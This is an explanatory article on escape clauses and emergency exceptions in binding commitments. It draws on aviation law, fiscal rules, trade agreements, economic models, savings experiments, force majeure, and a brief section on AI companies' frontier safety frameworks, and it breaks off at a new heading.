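# Escape clauses, emergency exceptions and overrides in binding commitments

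## What an escape clause is and what it is made of

An escape clause is a term in a commitment that permits departure from it under stated conditions. Treaties, contracts, constitutions, budget laws and company policies all contain such terms, and "exception" is the everyday word for them. People write them because drafters cannot foresee every situation in which a binding rule will apply.

US aviation law has an unusually short escape clause. Part 91 of the federal aviation regulations sets the general operating rules for aircraft, such as minimum altitudes and the need for clearance to enter busy airspace. The exception is section 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, which is three sentences long. The first makes the pilot in command the final authority over the operation of the aircraft. The second allows the pilot, in an in-flight emergency requiring immediate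 action, to deviate from any rule in Part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The third requires a pilot who has done so to send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report if the FAA asks for one.

Much longer exceptions in treaties and budget laws have the same parts, and drafting an exception largely means choosing each of them.

| Part | What it settles | In the aviation rule |
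|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or finding that must come first | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action |
| Decision-maker | Who may use the exception | The pilot in command, alone |
| Permitted departure | Which duties lapse, and how far | Any rule in Part 91, as far as the emergency requires |
| Duration | When the ordinary rule returns | When the emergency ends |
| Cost of use | What the user must pay, give up or suffer | A written report, on request |
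| Review afterwards | Who checks the decision, and with what power | The FAA, which can suspend the pilot's certificate, then an appeals board and the courts |

The emergency exception for pilots is narrower in practice than its wording suggests, because other people decide afterwards whether there was an emergency of the right kind. On the evening of October 31, 1985, William Chritton, an air-ambulance helicopter pilot in Missouri, set off in poor weather with a paramedic and a badly injured accident victim. He followed a highway at low altitude, ran into fog at a hill, turned back and hit power lines that were marked on his chart. The crash injured him and the paramedic, and the patient was dead at the scene. The FAA suspended his certificate for 60 days, and an administrative judge cut the suspension to 20. Chritton argued that the emergency exception excused him altogether.

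Chritton lost his case. In *William Roy Chritton, Jr., Petitioner, v. National Transportation Safety Board*, Hogan (1989), writing for a federal appeals court, accepted the board's view that the bad weather was foreseeable. Chritton had told the weather briefer before take-off that the readings scared him, and a pilot cannot rely on an emergency that he could and should have avoided. The patient's condition did not trigger the exception either, because the exception covers only unforeseeable conditions that arise after take-off, and it suspends the rules only while the emergency lasts. (The regulation then referred only to "an emergency", but the board already read this as "in-flight emergency", which is the current wording.) Hogan added that even a genuine emergency might not have excused Chritton, because he could have responded to the weather without flying so low.

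A flight instructor near Boston fared no better. Her radios seemed to fail, and she lost her bearings in snow showers. She strayed at 700 feet into the controlled airspace around Logan airport, where controllers had to shut runways and divert arriving flights. Aldrich (1996), in *Candace A. Quinn, Petitioner, v. David R. Hinson*, put the burden on the pilot and upheld a 45-day suspension because she had caused any emergency herself by not turning round when she saw the snow. The pilot's judgment therefore comes first but is not final, which is a large part of why such a broad permission does not make the rules it qualifies meaningless.

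A pilot who uses the exception, by contrast, faces almost no formal burden. Besides filing a report if asked, a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must tell controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015). Yet the same manual notes that some pilots are reluctant to report trouble that is not yet immediately dangerous. Fear of the regulator seems to be one reason. FLYING Magazine's *Can There Be Consequences for Declaring an Emergency in Flight?* describes an air-ambulance plane that crashed off Hawaii in December 2022 after an attitude instrument failed and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot never told controllers about the trouble, and investigators listed this as a contributing factor.

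Declaring an emergency by radio is a separate act from breaking a rule, and the FAA does not suspend a pilot's certificate for a declaration. But it can question the pilot's judgment, ask for a re-examination and pursue other violations that come to light. The evidence that pilots avoid declaring emergencies for fear of the consequences consists of a handful of accidents and the impressions of people who work with pilots, with no count of how many stay silent. Still, it suggests that the consequences people expect can deter them from using an exception, whatever the text prescribes, and that too much deterrence can be as dangerous as too little.

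### Exceptions and their neighbours

Several other devices release a party from a rule, and they differ in who acts, when they act, and what is left of the rule afterwards.

A waiver is permission not to meet a requirement in a particular case, while the requirement stays in force. The applicant must explain the departure beforehand, whereas a pilot in an emergency can act first and explain later. Under the eCFR's *Waiver policy and requirements*, a drone operator who wants to depart from certain flight rules must send the FAA a complete description of the planned operation and a justification. The agency may grant the waiver if it finds that the operation can be safe. The FAA's *Regulatory Waivers and Authorizations* describes a similar process for aerobatic displays.

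A derogation is a declared, temporary suspension of some treaty obligations during an emergency. Several human rights treaties let a state suspend certain civil liberties in a national crisis, provided it notifies the other parties or a monitoring body and accepts limits and review. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, treats derogation as a form of escape because the state neither leaves the treaty nor violates it.

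An override is a power to set a rule aside by decision, whether or not any particular event has occurred. Peru used one in 2020. Like about a hundred other countries, it has fiscal rules, which are standing numerical limits on a government's deficit, debt or spending. Its rules had an escape clause, but the government instead suspended the rules for two years by legislative decree. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, the IMF economists Gbohoui and Medas point out that the escape clause would have set conditions for returning to the rules.

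Amendment changes the commitment itself. Panama's law already allowed the government to relax its deficit limit by 2 percent of GDP in 2020, but the National Assembly passed new legislation to permit more. Withdrawal ends the commitment for the party that leaves. The United States, for example, left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and later rejoined. Most treaty withdrawal clauses require some months' notice but, as Helfer notes, no reasons, unlike an exception with a trigger.

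These distinctions matter because a party can use one device in place of another. A strict exception does little to constrain a party that can easily override the rule or amend it by its own vote. In Peru, the government argued that the pandemic required more flexibility than the escape clause allowed, and the country's independent fiscal council supported the suspension while asking for published reports on the emergency measures, so the case was not obviously an abuse. But the conditions that the drafters had attached to the escape clause had no effect, because the government did not need to use it.

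### The basic problem

Keeping a promise that has no exceptions may one day be disastrous. The party bound by it will then probably break it or abandon it entirely, and a promise that everyone expects to be broken under pressure is worth less from the start.

Fiscal rules are a fairly clear example, because many countries faced two large shocks under different rules. During the financial crisis of 2008–10, most fiscal rules had no provision for exceptional circumstances. Davoodi, Elger and colleagues (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, report that nearly 30 percent of countries with national rules modified or suspended them in those years, and that many of the suspensions came without any plan to return to compliance. Elsewhere, governments kept the rules formally in place but did not enforce them. Countries then added exceptions. When the pandemic began, two thirds of countries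 with fiscal rules had an escape clause, and more than 30 went on to use one.

Escape clauses did not stop governments from improvising during the pandemic. Nearly 20 countries changed their limits, and others suspended their rules ad hoc, in some cases because the written exception was too narrow. About 90 percent of countries with fiscal rules ran deficits above their limits in 2020. A written clause seems to give a government credibility while the rule is suspended. *Fiscal rules, escape clauses, and credit markets*, a study of 56 countries from 1985 to 2015, found that escape clauses softened the fall in bank lending during financial crises and lowered governments' borrowing costs, while deviations without a legal clause brought no similar benefit. But countries that draft careful clauses may also be ones that lenders trust for other reasons, so the clauses may explain only part of the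 benefit.

Helfer compares flexibility terms in international agreements to insurance policies, because a government unsure of its future will promise more and join more readily if it has a lawful way to cope when things go badly. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016), argues that since uncertainty is a major cause of broken agreements, states are less likely to renege on agreements designed to accommodate it.

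The opposite danger is that a promise with easy exceptions binds nobody. The person who decides whether an exception applies is often the one who wants to break the promise at that moment. That person may be acting in good faith. Chritton was trying to save a life, as the judge in his case said.

India used its fiscal escape clause in the financial year 2019/20, before the pandemic. Davoodi and colleagues trace the move partly to a cut in corporate income tax and a wish to boost investment. A government that cuts a tax and then invokes an exception to cover the lost revenue is responding to a shortfall it could have foreseen and avoided. India's clause did limit the deviation to half a percentage point of GDP.

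Gbohoui and Medas accordingly advise that the triggering events should be outside the government's control and defined numerically where possible. They also recommend a named authority to activate the clause, a timetable for returning to the rule, an effective control mechanism and a plan for explaining these arrangements to the public. Their list matches the parts of the aviation rule quite closely, but gives far more space to returning to the rule. An emergency in the air is over within hours, whereas a government can run excess deficits for years.

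Every escape clause involves a trade-off, however its parts are designed. Helfer observes that if an exception is too easy to use, it invites self-serving behaviour and cooperation breaks down, but if it is too hard to use, the parties may never agree at all, or may widely violate the agreement once compliance becomes burdensome. Political scientists have modelled this trade-off formally, usually by assuming that a party must give something up to use the exception.

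### Frontier safety frameworks

The same problem now arises in AI companies' commitments about their own products. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it will apply when its models reach given levels of dangerous capability. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) finds that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share a basic structure. Each company promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities during development and, if it finds them, to add safeguards that reduce the risk.

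The promise is therefore conditional from the start. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons, the company will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. Some of the promised measures are drastic. As of early 2026, OpenAI's framework called for a halt to further development at its highest risk level until safeguards met a specified standard.

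The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The promises have had some effect on conduct. Several developers applied stronger safeguards that year because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. But most of the commitments are voluntary, there are no standardised external audits, and research on AI companies' earlier voluntary pledges found that they kept some much better than others. California and the European Union have begun to require transparency and risk management by law, but it is too early to judge the results.

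Exceptions matter a great deal in documents of this kind because a company is most likely to want one when a model is finished or nearly so, and seldom while a dangerous capability is still hypothetical. By then the company has spent the money to train the model, customers are waiting, and a rival may be weeks from releasing something similar. These pressures all favour going ahead, and people who wrote the safeguard in calmer conditions may sincerely come to believe that the exception was meant for this case. Some frameworks even let a company relax its safeguards because of what a rival does.

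The pilot's position is easier than an AI company's. The emergency exception serves the same end as the rules it suspends, landing the aircraft safely, and the pilot is on board and shares the risk. An AI company that relaxes a safeguard may also believe it is reducing danger overall, for example because a less careful rival would otherwise lead the field. But much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside the company, and no regulator with the FAA's power to suspend a licence routinely reviews the decision afterwards.

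## The cost of using an exception

A party that must give something up each time it uses an exception will presumably save it for occasions that matter. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) formally modeled this idea in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* to explain why almost all trade agreements let governments suspend concessions, even though such clauses weaken the promise. They argue that governments include them because they sign without knowing how hard their own industries will lobby them in later years.

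### A price fixed in advance

The model has two identical countries that trade with each other. In every period, each government sets its import barriers by weighing consumers' interests, tariff revenue and the profits of its home firm. The weight on profits changes at random between periods because, for example, imports may surge or new technology may eliminate jobs in an industry and so reduce its political influence. Each government knows how much political pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces or how much either will face in the future.

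Both countries do better when both keep barriers low than when both raise them. But in any single period, each would do best by raising its own barriers while the other stays open, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The textbook remedy is a threat to retaliate forever against a country that cheats, which works as long as the temptation to cheat never grows too large. If the pressure to raise barriers varies randomly, it may one day become strong enough that one government cheats, the other retaliates, and the agreement ends.

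An escape clause gives each government another choice. It can raise its barriers for one period, pay a cost *k*, and go back to cooperating without any retaliation. Let *B* be what the government would gain by departing in this period, and let *K* be the most it would pay to keep the agreement alive. Its best course is then as follows:

- If *B* is below both *k* and *K*, it keeps its barriers low.
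- If *B* is at least *k*, and *k* is no more than *K*, it uses the exception and pays.
- If *B* and *k* are both above *K*, it abandons the agreement for good.

A government that cares little about the future has a low *K*, so the cost of using the exception must be low to keep it in the agreement. Nobody has to force a country to pay, because paying visibly shows its partners that it intends to return to compliance. The partners tolerate the departure because they may want to do the same later. The international institution only has to check that the country has paid and tell the others.

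The cost therefore has to be moderate. If *k* is very low, the agreement lasts, but governments use the exception so often that they don't cooperate much. If *k* is above *K*, nobody uses the exception, and the first severe shock ends the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner add an opening stage in which the two governments bargain over *k*. Because the governments are identical, they agree on the cost that makes the arrangement most valuable, or on *K* if that cost is above *K*.

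The claim that exceptions make agreements easier to reach rests on a different argument. The longer an agreement will last, the harder each side bargains over its terms, because it will be bound by them for longer. An exception makes the initial terms matter less, since a party can adjust its share of the gains later. The model supports this only loosely, because its countries are identical and have no unequal shares to bargain over. Rosendorff and Milner expect unequal countries to disagree about the cost of using the exception. A government that special interests capture easily will want that cost to be low, while one that is harder to capture will want it to be high.

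Like Helfer, Pelc (2016), in *Making and Bending International Rules*, treats flexibility as insurance that lets countries promise more. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify the cost of going back on a commitment as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments. A high cost of departure can therefore lead to weaker promises.

### A worked example

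Suppose that a party's benefit from departing from its commitment in a given year is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and that each departure harms others by 60. A departure is justified here if its benefit exceeds that harm, which happens in 40 percent of years. Only the party knows its benefit, so nobody else can tell which departures are justified. The party will use the exception whenever its benefit exceeds the cost of using it.

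| Cost of use | Share of years in which the party departs | Share of departures that are unjustified | Share of justified cases blocked | Average net gain per year, if the harmed parties receive the payment | Average net gain per year, if the payment is wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 0% | −10 | −10 |
| 20 | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0 | −16 |
| 60 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 8 | −16 |
| 90 | 10% | 0% | 75% | 3.5 | −5.5 |
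| No exception | 0% | none | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The net gain is the party's benefit minus the harm to others. A cost of 60 produces the largest net gain because it equals the harm the party causes. Lawyers and economists reason similarly when they argue that a party should be free to break a contract if it pays proper damages. At a cost of 20, the losses from bad departures cancel the gains from good ones, so the exception is no better than an absolute rule. A cost of 90 prevents most of the justified departures but still produces a larger net gain than an absolute rule.

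The last column shows that if the cost is pure waste, such as pointless paperwork or a fine whose proceeds are destroyed, every version of the exception does worse than an absolute rule that people keep. A wasteful penalty destroys something every time a party makes a justified departure, whereas compensation moves money from one party to another. In Rosendorff and Milner's game, the payment leaves the escaping country and never reaches its partner, so the exception is worthwhile only because it prevents breakdown.

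The agreement in the example could also break down. Suppose that staying in it is worth 70 to the party. The party will never accept a cost of 90, because it would rather quit the agreement in any year when departing is worth more than 70. That happens with a probability of 30 percent a year, so the agreement has less than a 3 percent chance of surviving ten years. If staying in is worth only 50, the party will not accept the ideal cost of 60. The highest cost it will accept is 50, at which it departs in half of all years, and a fifth of those departures are unjustified.

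The example assumes that the harm is fixed and known, but the harm from a departure may be hard to estimate even afterwards. It also counts the party's benefit in full, whatever its source. A government that gains campaign contributions by protecting an industry will pay a lot to keep doing it. Charging a price therefore favours parties that badly want to depart, whether or not their reasons are good.

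### Free exceptions and bars on reuse

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, studied world trade rules under which a government can invoke an exception without giving anything up. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty on which the World Trade Organization (WTO) built from 1995, governments promise not to raise tariffs above agreed ceilings. Bagwell and Staiger give each government two ceilings, a low one for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times, and assume that only the government knows how much political pressure it faces.

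The lower ceiling then has no effect. A government that wants a tariff above it can always announce that times are exceptional, and because the higher ceiling is only a maximum, the government doesn't have to charge that much. Two ceilings therefore do no better than the best single ceiling. An exception could be worth having if outsiders could verify the pressure, or if a government that invoked it had to charge exactly the higher tariff even when it would prefer a smaller one.

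One remedy is for a country that raises a tariff to compensate its trading partner, with larger payments for higher tariffs. Bagwell and Staiger prove that such payments can bring tariffs to the level that is best for both countries together if governments care enough about the future. The compensation column in the worked example shows a specific case of this. The WTO has never required cash payments, although some of its compensation rules may serve a similar purpose.

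Another remedy is to make the exception unavailable for a while after each use, instead of charging for it. Under the WTO's Safeguards Agreement, a government that protects an industry for a number of years must then wait the same number of years before protecting it in this way again. In Bagwell and Staiger's version, a government that uses the exception in one period cannot use it in the next. A government under mild pressure will then hold back in case the pressure is worse next time. They show that this rule improves on a single ceiling if governments are patient, the higher ceiling is only slightly above the lower one, and all levels of pressure are about equally likely.

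In the worked example, a perfectly patient party that is barred from using the exception for a year after each use will behave as if each use cost it about 27. Longer bars raise this implicit cost but also block justified departures while they run. The best length is about three years, which gives an average net gain of 2.6 a year, compared with 8 for a well-chosen compensation payment. A bar on reuse is therefore a weak substitute for compensation in this example, though it is better than a free exception and nobody has to collect any money.

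Both calculations assume that pressure in one year is unrelated to pressure in the next, but real emergencies can last more than a year. A party may have a better case for the exception in the second year of a long crisis than in the first, and a bar on reuse would prevent it from using the exception again.

### Limits, overrides and checks

Sometimes the cost of an exception falls on whoever overrides the decision-maker. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Average inflation falls, but the banker also does too little to support the economy after a shock. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but using it is costly to the government.

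After an ordinary shock, dismissing the banker is not worth the cost, so the banker can ignore the government's wishes. After an extreme shock, dismissal would be worth the cost, so the banker gives way. The override can shape policy without the government ever using it, so a count of how often parties use an exception may understate its influence. British law similarly lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances. But Lohmann's results depend on the strong assumptions that the government can precisely choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of dismissal, and that people believe its threat to intervene.

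*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) examines when a plain limit is the best rule available. Its main case is a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. That person will later learn how urgent current spending is, but nobody else will be able to check. Complete freedom would let the person respond to an emergency but also overspend, while a rule that removes all choice would prevent both. A plain limit is a compromise that lets the person spend freely up to a ceiling but never beyond it.

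The best rule always includes a ceiling on spending. Let θ be the urgency of current spending, and let β, a number between 0 and 1, measure self-control, with lower values meaning stronger temptation. When choosing, someone with urgency θ behaves as their earlier, untempted self would with urgency θ/β. Suppose urgency never exceeds 100 and β is 0.8. A person with urgency 90 will want to spend as if it were 112.5, which is more than the earlier self would approve even in the worst possible emergency. Extra freedom at the top of the range only produces overspending, so the best rule treats everyone there alike.

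Whether the ceiling should be the whole rule depends on how common different levels of urgency are. With *F*(θ) as the share of cases at or below urgency θ, and *f*(θ) as the density of cases at that level, Amador and colleagues prove that a plain limit is best if and only if

*F*(θ) + (1 − β) θ *f*(θ)

never falls as θ rises, over the range of cases below the ceiling. In practice, cases must not thin out too fast as urgency increases. If β is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in urgency may reduce the density by at most about 3 percent. If β is 0.9, the allowance is about 11 percent, so a plain limit is very likely to be best when temptation is mild.

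To see the reason for the condition, suppose a narrow band of spending levels below the ceiling is banned. People who would have chosen a level inside the band must move to one of its edges. The ban helps when they move down and spend less, but hurts when they move up and spend more. If the number of people falls sharply as urgency rises across the band, most are near the lower edge and move down, so the more complicated rule does better. A wasteful penalty can also be worthwhile, for instance when it applies to a middling level of urgency that rarely occurs.

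The same mathematics applies to a constitution that caps public spending, if citizens value the spending but the government of the day values it more. However, the model has no compensation payments and no one to check how urgent the need is. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) lets the rule-maker pay to verify the claims of a better-informed agent who always wants to go too far. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent is free to act below the limit but must submit to a check before exceeding it. When checking is more expensive, the best rule can take odder forms, such as checking only mid-sized requests.

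Trade agreements work in a similar way. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a system in which governments set tariffs freely below a ceiling but must have the circumstances verified before exceeding it. Governments use both options. Beshkar and Bond report that 54 percent of sectors worldwide had tariffs below their ceilings in 2007, and between 1995 and 2010 governments opened safeguard cases affecting more than 1,600 narrowly defined sectors. Safeguards are one of several ways to exceed a ceiling.

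### Expecting the exception

All these models describe how a party will behave once it has an exception. Other people may also change their behaviour because the exception exists, and *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) shows that this can make even a well-chosen cost ineffective.

His example is a government that has fixed its exchange rate but may devalue in bad times if it accepts some political damage. Workers negotiate wages before anyone knows how the economy will do. If they expect a devaluation, which would raise prices, they ask for higher wages. If the government then holds the rate, labour is too expensive and unemployment rises, so the workers' expectation itself makes devaluation more tempting. If they had expected the rate to hold, wages would have stayed lower and the government would have had less reason to devalue.

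The same fixed cost of devaluing can lead to very different outcomes, depending on what workers expect. In one of Obstfeld's numerical cases, the government devalues in 13.5 percent of periods if workers expect devaluation to be rare, and in 44.6 percent if they expect it to be common. He measures the damage by how much larger economic shocks would have to be to do equal harm under an ideal policy. They would have to be 190 percent larger if workers expect devaluation to be rare, 216 percent larger with an exchange rate that never changes, and 265 percent larger if workers expect devaluation to be common. The exception improves on the rigid rule if people trust the government to use it sparingly, but otherwise does more harm.

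The danger of an exception depends on the policymaker. When the policymaker is less tempted to devalue and more averse to inflation, Obstfeld finds a single outcome, in which the exception beats the rigid rule, 26 percent versus 41 percent. When the temptation is stronger, there can be three outcomes, two of them far worse than a rigid rule. Nobody designing a real commitment would know the numbers well enough to be sure which case applied, and Obstfeld concludes that this uncertainty makes exceptions look even worse.

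### Compensation in world trade

Governments have used exceptions in trade agreements for decades, and that record is the main test of the idea that parties use an exception less when they must give up more to use it. Article XIX of the GATT let a country raise barriers when imports caused or threatened serious injury to one of its industries. The country then had to compensate the affected exporters, typically by lowering other barriers, or accept equivalent retaliation. *The GATT Provisions on Compensation and Retaliation*, a 1973 study by the US executive branch, explains that members had exchanged tariff cuts reciprocally, and that compensation or retaliation restored the balance when one of them withdrew a cut.

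Governments used this exception sparingly. Rosendorff and Milner count 150 uses from 1950 to 1994, compared with more than two thousand antidumping actions since 1970. (An antidumping duty is an extra tariff on imports that a government finds are priced below fair value, and it involves no compensation.) In the United States, escape clause cases never averaged more than 11 a year, while antidumping cases and cases against foreign subsidies together peaked at an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s. Governments also pressed exporting countries into "voluntary" limits on their sales. The exporters often agreed because scarcity let them charge higher prices, which amounted to a kind of compensation.

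Rosendorff and Milner read these figures as evidence that parties choose the cheapest way out. That is plausible, but Article XIX differed from the other routes both in requiring compensation and in demanding the strongest proof of injury. The figures therefore cannot separate the effect of having to compensate from the effect of having to prove a case.

The creation of the WTO in 1995 provided a better test. Negotiators thought that Article XIX had become too burdensome and that governments were avoiding it. They banned voluntary export limits and suspended exporters' right to retaliate during the first three years of a safeguard, which largely removed the need to compensate them. If the need to compensate or the risk of retaliation had been the main deterrent, use should have jumped. Bown (2002) counts only 20 safeguard measures in the WTO's first five years, or about four a year, compared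 with 3.2 a year in the last decade under the old rules. Governments imposed 333 antidumping measures between 1995 and 1997.

Pelc finds that governments had already largely abandoned compensation as a condition of using an escape clause, and that the obligation to justify the exception replaced it. A government that wanted relief had to show that the required circumstances existed, and the prospect of failing deterred weak claims.

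This is awkward for the cost models. Rosendorff and Milner count the expense of gathering evidence as part of the cost of use, so one can save their theory by treating justification as another cost. But nobody measures that cost, and the theory is difficult to test if anything that discourages use can count as one. Justification also works differently from compensation. A payment is equally expensive for honest and dishonest parties, so it screens them by how much they want to depart from the commitment. Evidence is usually easier to produce when a party's claim is true, so requiring it screens parties by whether the trigger has occurred.

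Requiring a party to justify its use of an exception also undermines the assumption that only that party can know its circumstances. Bagwell and Staiger acknowledge this, noting that the WTO settles disputes more effectively than the GATT did and may be relying on investigation to do what compensation once did. Models with costly verification, such as Halac and Yared's, seem closer to what the WTO became. But these models apply only where someone is able and willing to do the checking. Where nobody is, the older argument for making a party give something up to use an exception still holds.

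Having to justify the use of an exception can also make it almost unusable. The WTO's general exceptions let a government defend measures that protect things such as public health, without requiring compensation. Rangel's *WTO General Exceptions* counts 48 attempts to rely on them, of which two succeeded. Rangel wrote for Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against these rules, and the count covers only measures that another country challenged. Even so, a success rate of about 4 percent suggests that a demanding burden of proof can restrict an exception as much as a heavy compensation requirement.

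When governments find one form of trade protection costly, they may switch to another. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati called this the law of constant protection, although Pelc notes that Bhagwati doubted it held over the long run. Negotiators made safeguards less costly to use, but antidumping duties still required no compensation at all, which may partly explain why governments made little use of safeguards after 1995. The cost of an exception has to be compared with the cost of the party's other options, including the overrides and amendments that Peru and Panama used during the pandemic.

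### Experiments on savings and personal goals

Trade data cannot show what would have happened under a different rule. Experiments can, although most of them study individuals.

Sharif and Shu (2017), in *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves*, tested goals that allow a few costly exceptions. In one experiment, participants earned money for doing a short, dull task each day, with a bonus for meeting a weekly goal. One group had to work all seven days, and another had to work any five. A third had a seven-day goal but could skip up to two days by declaring an emergency. Both the second and third groups could earn the bonus with five days of work, yet 53 percent of the group with emergency days met the goal, compared with 26 percent of the five-day group and 21 percent of the seven-day group.

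Sharif and Shu's explanation is that people aim for the strict target and are reluctant to spend their reserve in case they need it more later. Bagwell and Staiger's bar on reuse has a similar logic, since using the exception now means not having it later. People with a reserve could also miss a day and still succeed, whereas those with the strict goal failed after one missed day. Participants lost no money by declaring an emergency, and much of the deterrent was psychological.

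In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, Beshears and colleagues (2020) let people divide money between an ordinary account and one that restricted early withdrawals. They randomly assigned participants to a 10 percent penalty, a 20 percent penalty, or a complete ban on early withdrawals. When both accounts paid the same interest, stricter accounts attracted more money, and the account with a complete ban attracted the most. When the restricted account paid a higher rate, the penalty made much less difference.

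The pattern suggests that some people know they will be tempted and want a strict rule. Others seem to have wanted only the interest. But the experiment measured how much people deposited, and a large deposit does not show that a ban was good for them. A person who locks up money and then loses a job may regret it. The two studies are compatible, since the first compared a costly exception with free slack and no slack, and the second compared different degrees of strictness. Neither shows that one cost is ideal.

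These results apply only partly to organisations. A government or company can be tempted to favour the present, as a saver can, and Amador and colleagues extend their model from savers to governments, though not to companies. But in the experiments, the person who set the goal was also the one who felt reluctant to use the exception and lost the bonus. In an organisation, the executives who invoke an exception may bear none of its cost, because shareholders or taxpayers pay. Obstfeld similarly argues that a government's policymaker must face a personal penalty, such as a salary cut, because a cost to society will not lead the policymaker to make the right decisions. Staff also change, and a manager who inherits a commitment may feel little of the guilt that keeps someone to a personal goal.

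The experiments found that a reserve people are reluctant to use works better than the same amount of free slack, and this probably applies to organisations too. An organisation could create such a reserve by allowing a small number of exceptions over a fixed period and making each use visible. The size of the effect is unknown, since the experiments lasted days or months and involved small sums.

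### The case for having no exception

A rule works better without an exception when departures are hardly ever justified. In the worked example, if the harm to others were 100 or more, no departure would be worthwhile, and using an exception would make things worse. An absolute rule is also better if the cost of using an exception is wasted and people would keep the absolute rule anyway. Obstfeld adds the case in which merely expecting a departure increases the pressure to depart.

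An exception can also harm the other parties, even if nobody ever uses it. A commitment is often useful because others can plan around it, and Helfer points out that states have less reason to invest in complying if they fear their partners will later shirk.

The usual argument against rigid rules is that people discard them. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, an absolute rule is a rule whose exception has a prohibitive cost, and a severe enough shock will eventually end it. Governments abandoned many fiscal rules in the financial crisis of 2008–10, which fits this account. A comparison between an absolute rule and one with an exception should therefore include what happens when the absolute rule breaks, as well as what happens while it holds.

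In 1992 Britain and Italy left the Exchange Rate Mechanism, the system that tied European currencies together. Rosendorff and Milner attribute such exits to the system's growing rigidity, as members became less willing to allow adjustments. Obstfeld's 1991 model offers another possible explanation. As long as devaluation remained an option, people could come to expect it and so make it more likely. The two exits alone are not enough to show which mechanism mattered more.

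The disagreement is largely about whether a rigid rule would hold. In his figures for a fixed exchange rate, Obstfeld assumes that the rate never changes, while Rosendorff and Milner assume that a party can always leave. Many treaties without exceptions do let parties leave. Several Cold War arms control agreements had no clause for suspending them temporarily, but some let a party withdraw after giving notice. If leaving is easy, the main effect of removing the exception is that a party that might have set the rule aside for a year leaves it permanently.

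An absolute rule is more believable when the party bound by it has given up the means of breaking it. When Obstfeld wrote, European governments could keep separate currencies with adjustable exchange rates, or adopt a single currency and have no exchange rate left to devalue. A shared currency would have been much harder to abandon than a written promise never to devalue.

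## Triggers and who judges them

When an exception puts little burden on the party using it, its main limit is the trigger. A trigger hardly restrains a party that can declare it met, so who judges matters as well as the wording. Contract law has a long record on both points, because a party that wants to escape a bargain usually faces another that will go to court to enforce it.

### Force majeure, test by test

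A force majeure clause excuses a party from performing a contract when events outside its control prevent performance. For example, if a company has promised to deliver steel pipe by June and a flood shuts its factory in May, the clause might excuse it from delivering on time. In France, the general law provides this excuse even if the contract doesn't mention it. DWF's *COVID-19 contractual obligations force majeure under French law* contrasts this with English law, where the parties must write the excuse into their contract. The tests for whether an event qualifies are similar in most places.

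The company needs a qualifying event. Many clauses list some, such as floods, wars and epidemics, and add a general phrase for anything similar. The French rule, given in English in French Business Law's *Article 1218 of the French Civil Code*, describes the qualities an event must have rather than naming events. A list settles many arguments in advance, but a company hit by an unlisted event may get no relief, because some courts, including New York's, read the general phrase narrowly.

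The event must also lie outside the company's control. A flood qualifies, unless the company caused it by leaving its own sluice gate open. Trans-Lex's *Principle VI.3* (2016), a statement of rules common to international business contracts, refers to a party's "typical sphere of control". That sphere presumably includes the company's own machinery, so a breakdown would not qualify even if the company could not have prevented it.

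Both texts also require that the company could not reasonably have foreseen the event when it signed. A company that builds a factory on a flood plain may fail this test if the factory floods. Bangladesh Petroleum Exploration & Production failed it in an arbitration that the law firm White & Case describes. The company argued that a court injunction excused it from paying for gas delivered under a 2006 contract. The injunction dated from 2005, and the tribunal held that an event both sides knew about before signing was foreseeable and therefore no excuse. Foreseeability is hard to judge because almost any disaster resembles one that has happened before.

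A flood excuses a late delivery only if it caused the delay. A company that never ordered the steel it needed would have missed the deadline anyway, so the flood doesn't excuse it. A model clause from the law firm CMS excuses a failure only "if and to the extent that" the event caused it, so a two-week closure caused by flooding would excuse roughly two weeks of delay.

Even then, the company must do what it reasonably can to limit the harm, perhaps by buying pipe from another maker. It must also tell the customer promptly. The CMS clause requires written notice within a set number of days, which gives the customer time to look elsewhere. The company also has to explain what happened while events are fresh, which makes it harder to invent an excuse months later.

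If the customer disputes any of this, the company generally has to prove its case. *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (Laster, 2018), a Delaware judgment on a failed merger, cites the general rule that a party relying on an exception must prove the facts that make it apply. One reason is that this party often has the best information about what happened. Quinn, the flight instructor who strayed into Logan's airspace, had the same burden of proof.

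A successful claim does not always end the contract. Under the French article, a permanent obstacle ends it, but a temporary one only suspends the duty to perform, unless the delay justifies termination.

### When the contract has no clause

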